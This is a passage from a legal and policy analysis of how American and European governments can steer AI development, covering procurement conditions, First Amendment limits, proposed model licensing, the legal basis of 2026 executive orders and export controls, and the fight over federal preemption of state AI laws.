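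The distinction also applies to the federal government. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced strikers.

### The European rule for purchases

EU law applies a similar test to every public purchase above a certain value. Under a 2014 directive, the criteria for choosing a supplier must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, meaning what the government is buying. The criteria can concern any stage of a product's life, including how the supplier makes it.

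Two court cases show which conditions a public buyer may attach. Helsinki could award extra points to bus companies with quieter and cleaner buses, because those buses would serve its own passengers and residents. An Austrian public buyer gave renewable electricity a weight of 45 percent when scoring bids, which the court accepted in principle. But the buyer scored bidders on how much renewable electricity they could supply beyond what it would use, and the court rejected that measure in 2003 because it rewarded bidders for power they would sell to others.

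A city buying software to rank housing applications could therefore award points for clear explanations of each decision, but not for a general company pledge to use AI responsibly. The directive also requires buyers, except in justified cases, to take disabled users into account when writing specifications for products that people will use.

The European rule may reach further with AI than with buses. Training is part of how a developer makes a model, so a buyer could favour a model that took less electricity to train. The developer sells the same model to everyone, so the criterion could also affect other customers. One city's order is unlikely to lead a developer to retrain a frontier model, but a large group of public buyers might influence how developers train the next one.

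### Conditions that control speech

American courts are stricter when a condition concerns what a company or charity may say. Congress funded groups that fight HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the condition for American groups. The government may decide which activities its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

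Under this rule, a federal agency can buy a chatbot that gives its staff politically neutral answers. It could not require the vendor, as a condition of winning the contract, to change the chatbot it sells to the public or to adopt an official position on diversity. The General Services Administration's clause is probably allowed because it sets a test for the system that the government uses.

Lawful speech conditions have limited power to steer AI, because a vendor can meet them with a separate version for government and leave its main product unchanged. Anthropic has built such a version, Claude Gov, though for other reasons. A condition that covered the main product would have more effect on AI's development but would be much easier to challenge.

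Officials can also control speech without writing a condition. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the association. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing its speech.

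Vague permit standards invite this kind of pressure. An official could hint that a model would pass more quickly if it criticised the president less, and a developer that wanted to launch would have little reason to sue. Published standards make such a hint easier to prove, because the developer can show it had already met them.

### Which parts of a model are speech

Several researchers have proposed licensing AI models much as agencies certify aircraft and approve drugs. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how such a scheme could fail in court, and much of their paper is about whether free-speech law would allow it.

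Courts will probably protect as speech the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model, but not its weights, the trillions of numbers that training produces. Engineers write algorithms, read them and discuss them with each other. People don't exchange ideas by discussing individual weights, which serve to instruct a machine. The main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. Lower courts treated the source code, which people can read, as speech. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so the question is still open.

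Mark and Scher think courts would protect what a model writes, both as the speech of the person using the model and because people have a right to receive information. They doubt courts would treat the model itself as a speaker.

Even if models are speech, licensing them could be lawful. Courts allow some permit requirements for speech, such as those for marches, if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. The government's voluntary review of new models under the June 2026 order would fail most of these tests if it became compulsory. Its standards are classified, and it gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. Classifying AI research as secret would face a far higher bar, because the government would have to show that publishing it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

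Mark and Scher's defence of safety licences applies only partly to steering. If a court decided that a licence condition restricted speech because of its content, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Preventing help with biological weapons could be a compelling reason. Better service for rural hospitals is a worthy aim, but few judges would call it compelling. Steering conditions therefore have to avoid restricting speech based on its content. A requirement that a medical chatbot work equally well in Spanish might pass as neutral, but a requirement that it praise trade unions would not. China's political conditions on chatbots would almost certainly fail in an American court.

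### Why a licence would need a new law

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to create any general licence for AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so licensing AI models would surely count as such a question. That year, the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body that works on AI, can publish standards but cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them.

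Licensing would be slow even under a new law. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. By then, developers may have replaced the model that prompted the rule. Congress could shorten the process, and the usual procedure already exempts contracts and grants, which is one advantage of steering through purchasing.

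### Whether the 2026 reviews had legal authority

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order cites no statute. It argues that courts would therefore have quickly blocked a mandatory licence, so the administration had to make the scheme voluntary. On this view, the order is lawful partly because compliance is voluntary.

The counterargument is that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 under threat, because the request came so soon after the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI could have argued that the request was really an order without legal authority, but it complied. Just Security adds that leading developers have their own reasons to join, since a "trusted partners" scheme can protect their market position. Companies that benefit from the arrangement are unlikely to challenge it, so the courts may never rule on it.

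The export controls had a better legal basis. Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power over exports in 2018, and the department's rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That may explain why its letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The weak point is that Fable's customers receive answers to their questions, not the model itself. Since 2009, the department's guidance has treated renting out computing power over the internet as a service, not an export. Anthropic could have raised this in court, but the 2018 law exempts the department's decisions from the usual form of judicial review, which would have made the case hard to win.

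Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed the powers that the government already had. Asked whether these could support a full licensing system, they answered "no". They did find several powers that could do part of the job, though few of them would help with a public goal:

| Existing power | What it allows | Use for a public goal |
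|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collect information from companies, put defence contracts first, subsidise production | Limited to national defence, which includes emergency preparedness |
| Export controls | Require licences for some software, data and goods | Little, because they apply to foreign access |
| Emergency economic powers | Impose sanctions during a declared emergency | Very little |
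| Funding conditions | Set terms for contracts, and perhaps grants | The most promising |
| Consumer protection law | Punish unfair or deceptive business practices | Could enforce a company's own public promises |

Debates about steering pay too little attention to consumer protection law. If a robotaxi company advertised a service for wheelchair users and did not provide it, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive, even if no permit mentioned access. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The risk of enforcement could make voluntary promises more useful to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

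### Why cities often cannot act

American cities have only the powers that their states give them. In 2017, Texas took away Austin's power to regulate ride-hailing and barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles.

Federal law can also prevent a city from steering an industry. New York wanted hybrid taxis, so it raised the maximum that owners could charge drivers to lease a hybrid and lowered it for other cars. In 2010 a federal appeals court blocked the policy, because only the federal government may regulate fuel economy. City rules on wheelchair access are less likely to be blocked, because federal disability law sets a minimum and lets states and cities require more.

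### The December order and Congress

Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, this one created a Justice Department task force to sue states and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws they consider onerous. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) lists pressure through federal funding among the order's main elements.

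The threat to withhold money has a legal weakness like the one in *Nollan*, because conditions on grants to states must relate to the purpose of the grant. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress reduce highway grants to states with a low drinking age because drunk driving by young people makes highways less safe. The connection between rural broadband and rules for AI models is much weaker.

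The lawsuits have had one early success. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act in April 2026, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. Because Colorado gave way so quickly, the case is weak evidence of how a contested one would end. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks litigation alone cannot stop the states.

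The order also told officials that the preemption law they proposed to Congress should not override state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or states' own purchasing and use of AI. Even under the administration's plan, then, states would keep two of the tools for steering AI toward public goals, their purchasing and most of their data centre rules.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House released a framework that again urged Congress to override state laws, but the framework itself changed no law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

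A bipartisan House draft followed in June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states and cities for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. They could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies offer and use AI products. For example, a state could require a hospital chatbot to answer in Spanish but could not tell its developer to train on more Spanish text. The draft would leave states mostly with conditions that call for cheap local changes. In the example of the two car designs, such conditions led to side versions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

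Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The power to block models would have supplied the legal authority that the June order lacked. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September.

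The November elections made broad preemption less likely. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects the state laws to survive and probably multiply because the result closed the Republican path to preemption for at least two years. Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* had already predicted that Democrats might negotiate over narrow subjects such as child safety but would resist replacing state laws wholesale.

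Democrats cannot easily pass a law either. WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators and 256 Democratic House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House, so a bill that Trump opposed would need at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as a reason to settle on light regulation, which the article's publisher, the libertarian Cato Institute, would prefer anyway. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state rules.

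Any compromise is likely to focus on safety, as the 2026 drafts did. The parts of the House draft closest to steering are offers of support that developers could ignore, including public data, prize-style "grand challenges" and a national computing resource for researchers.
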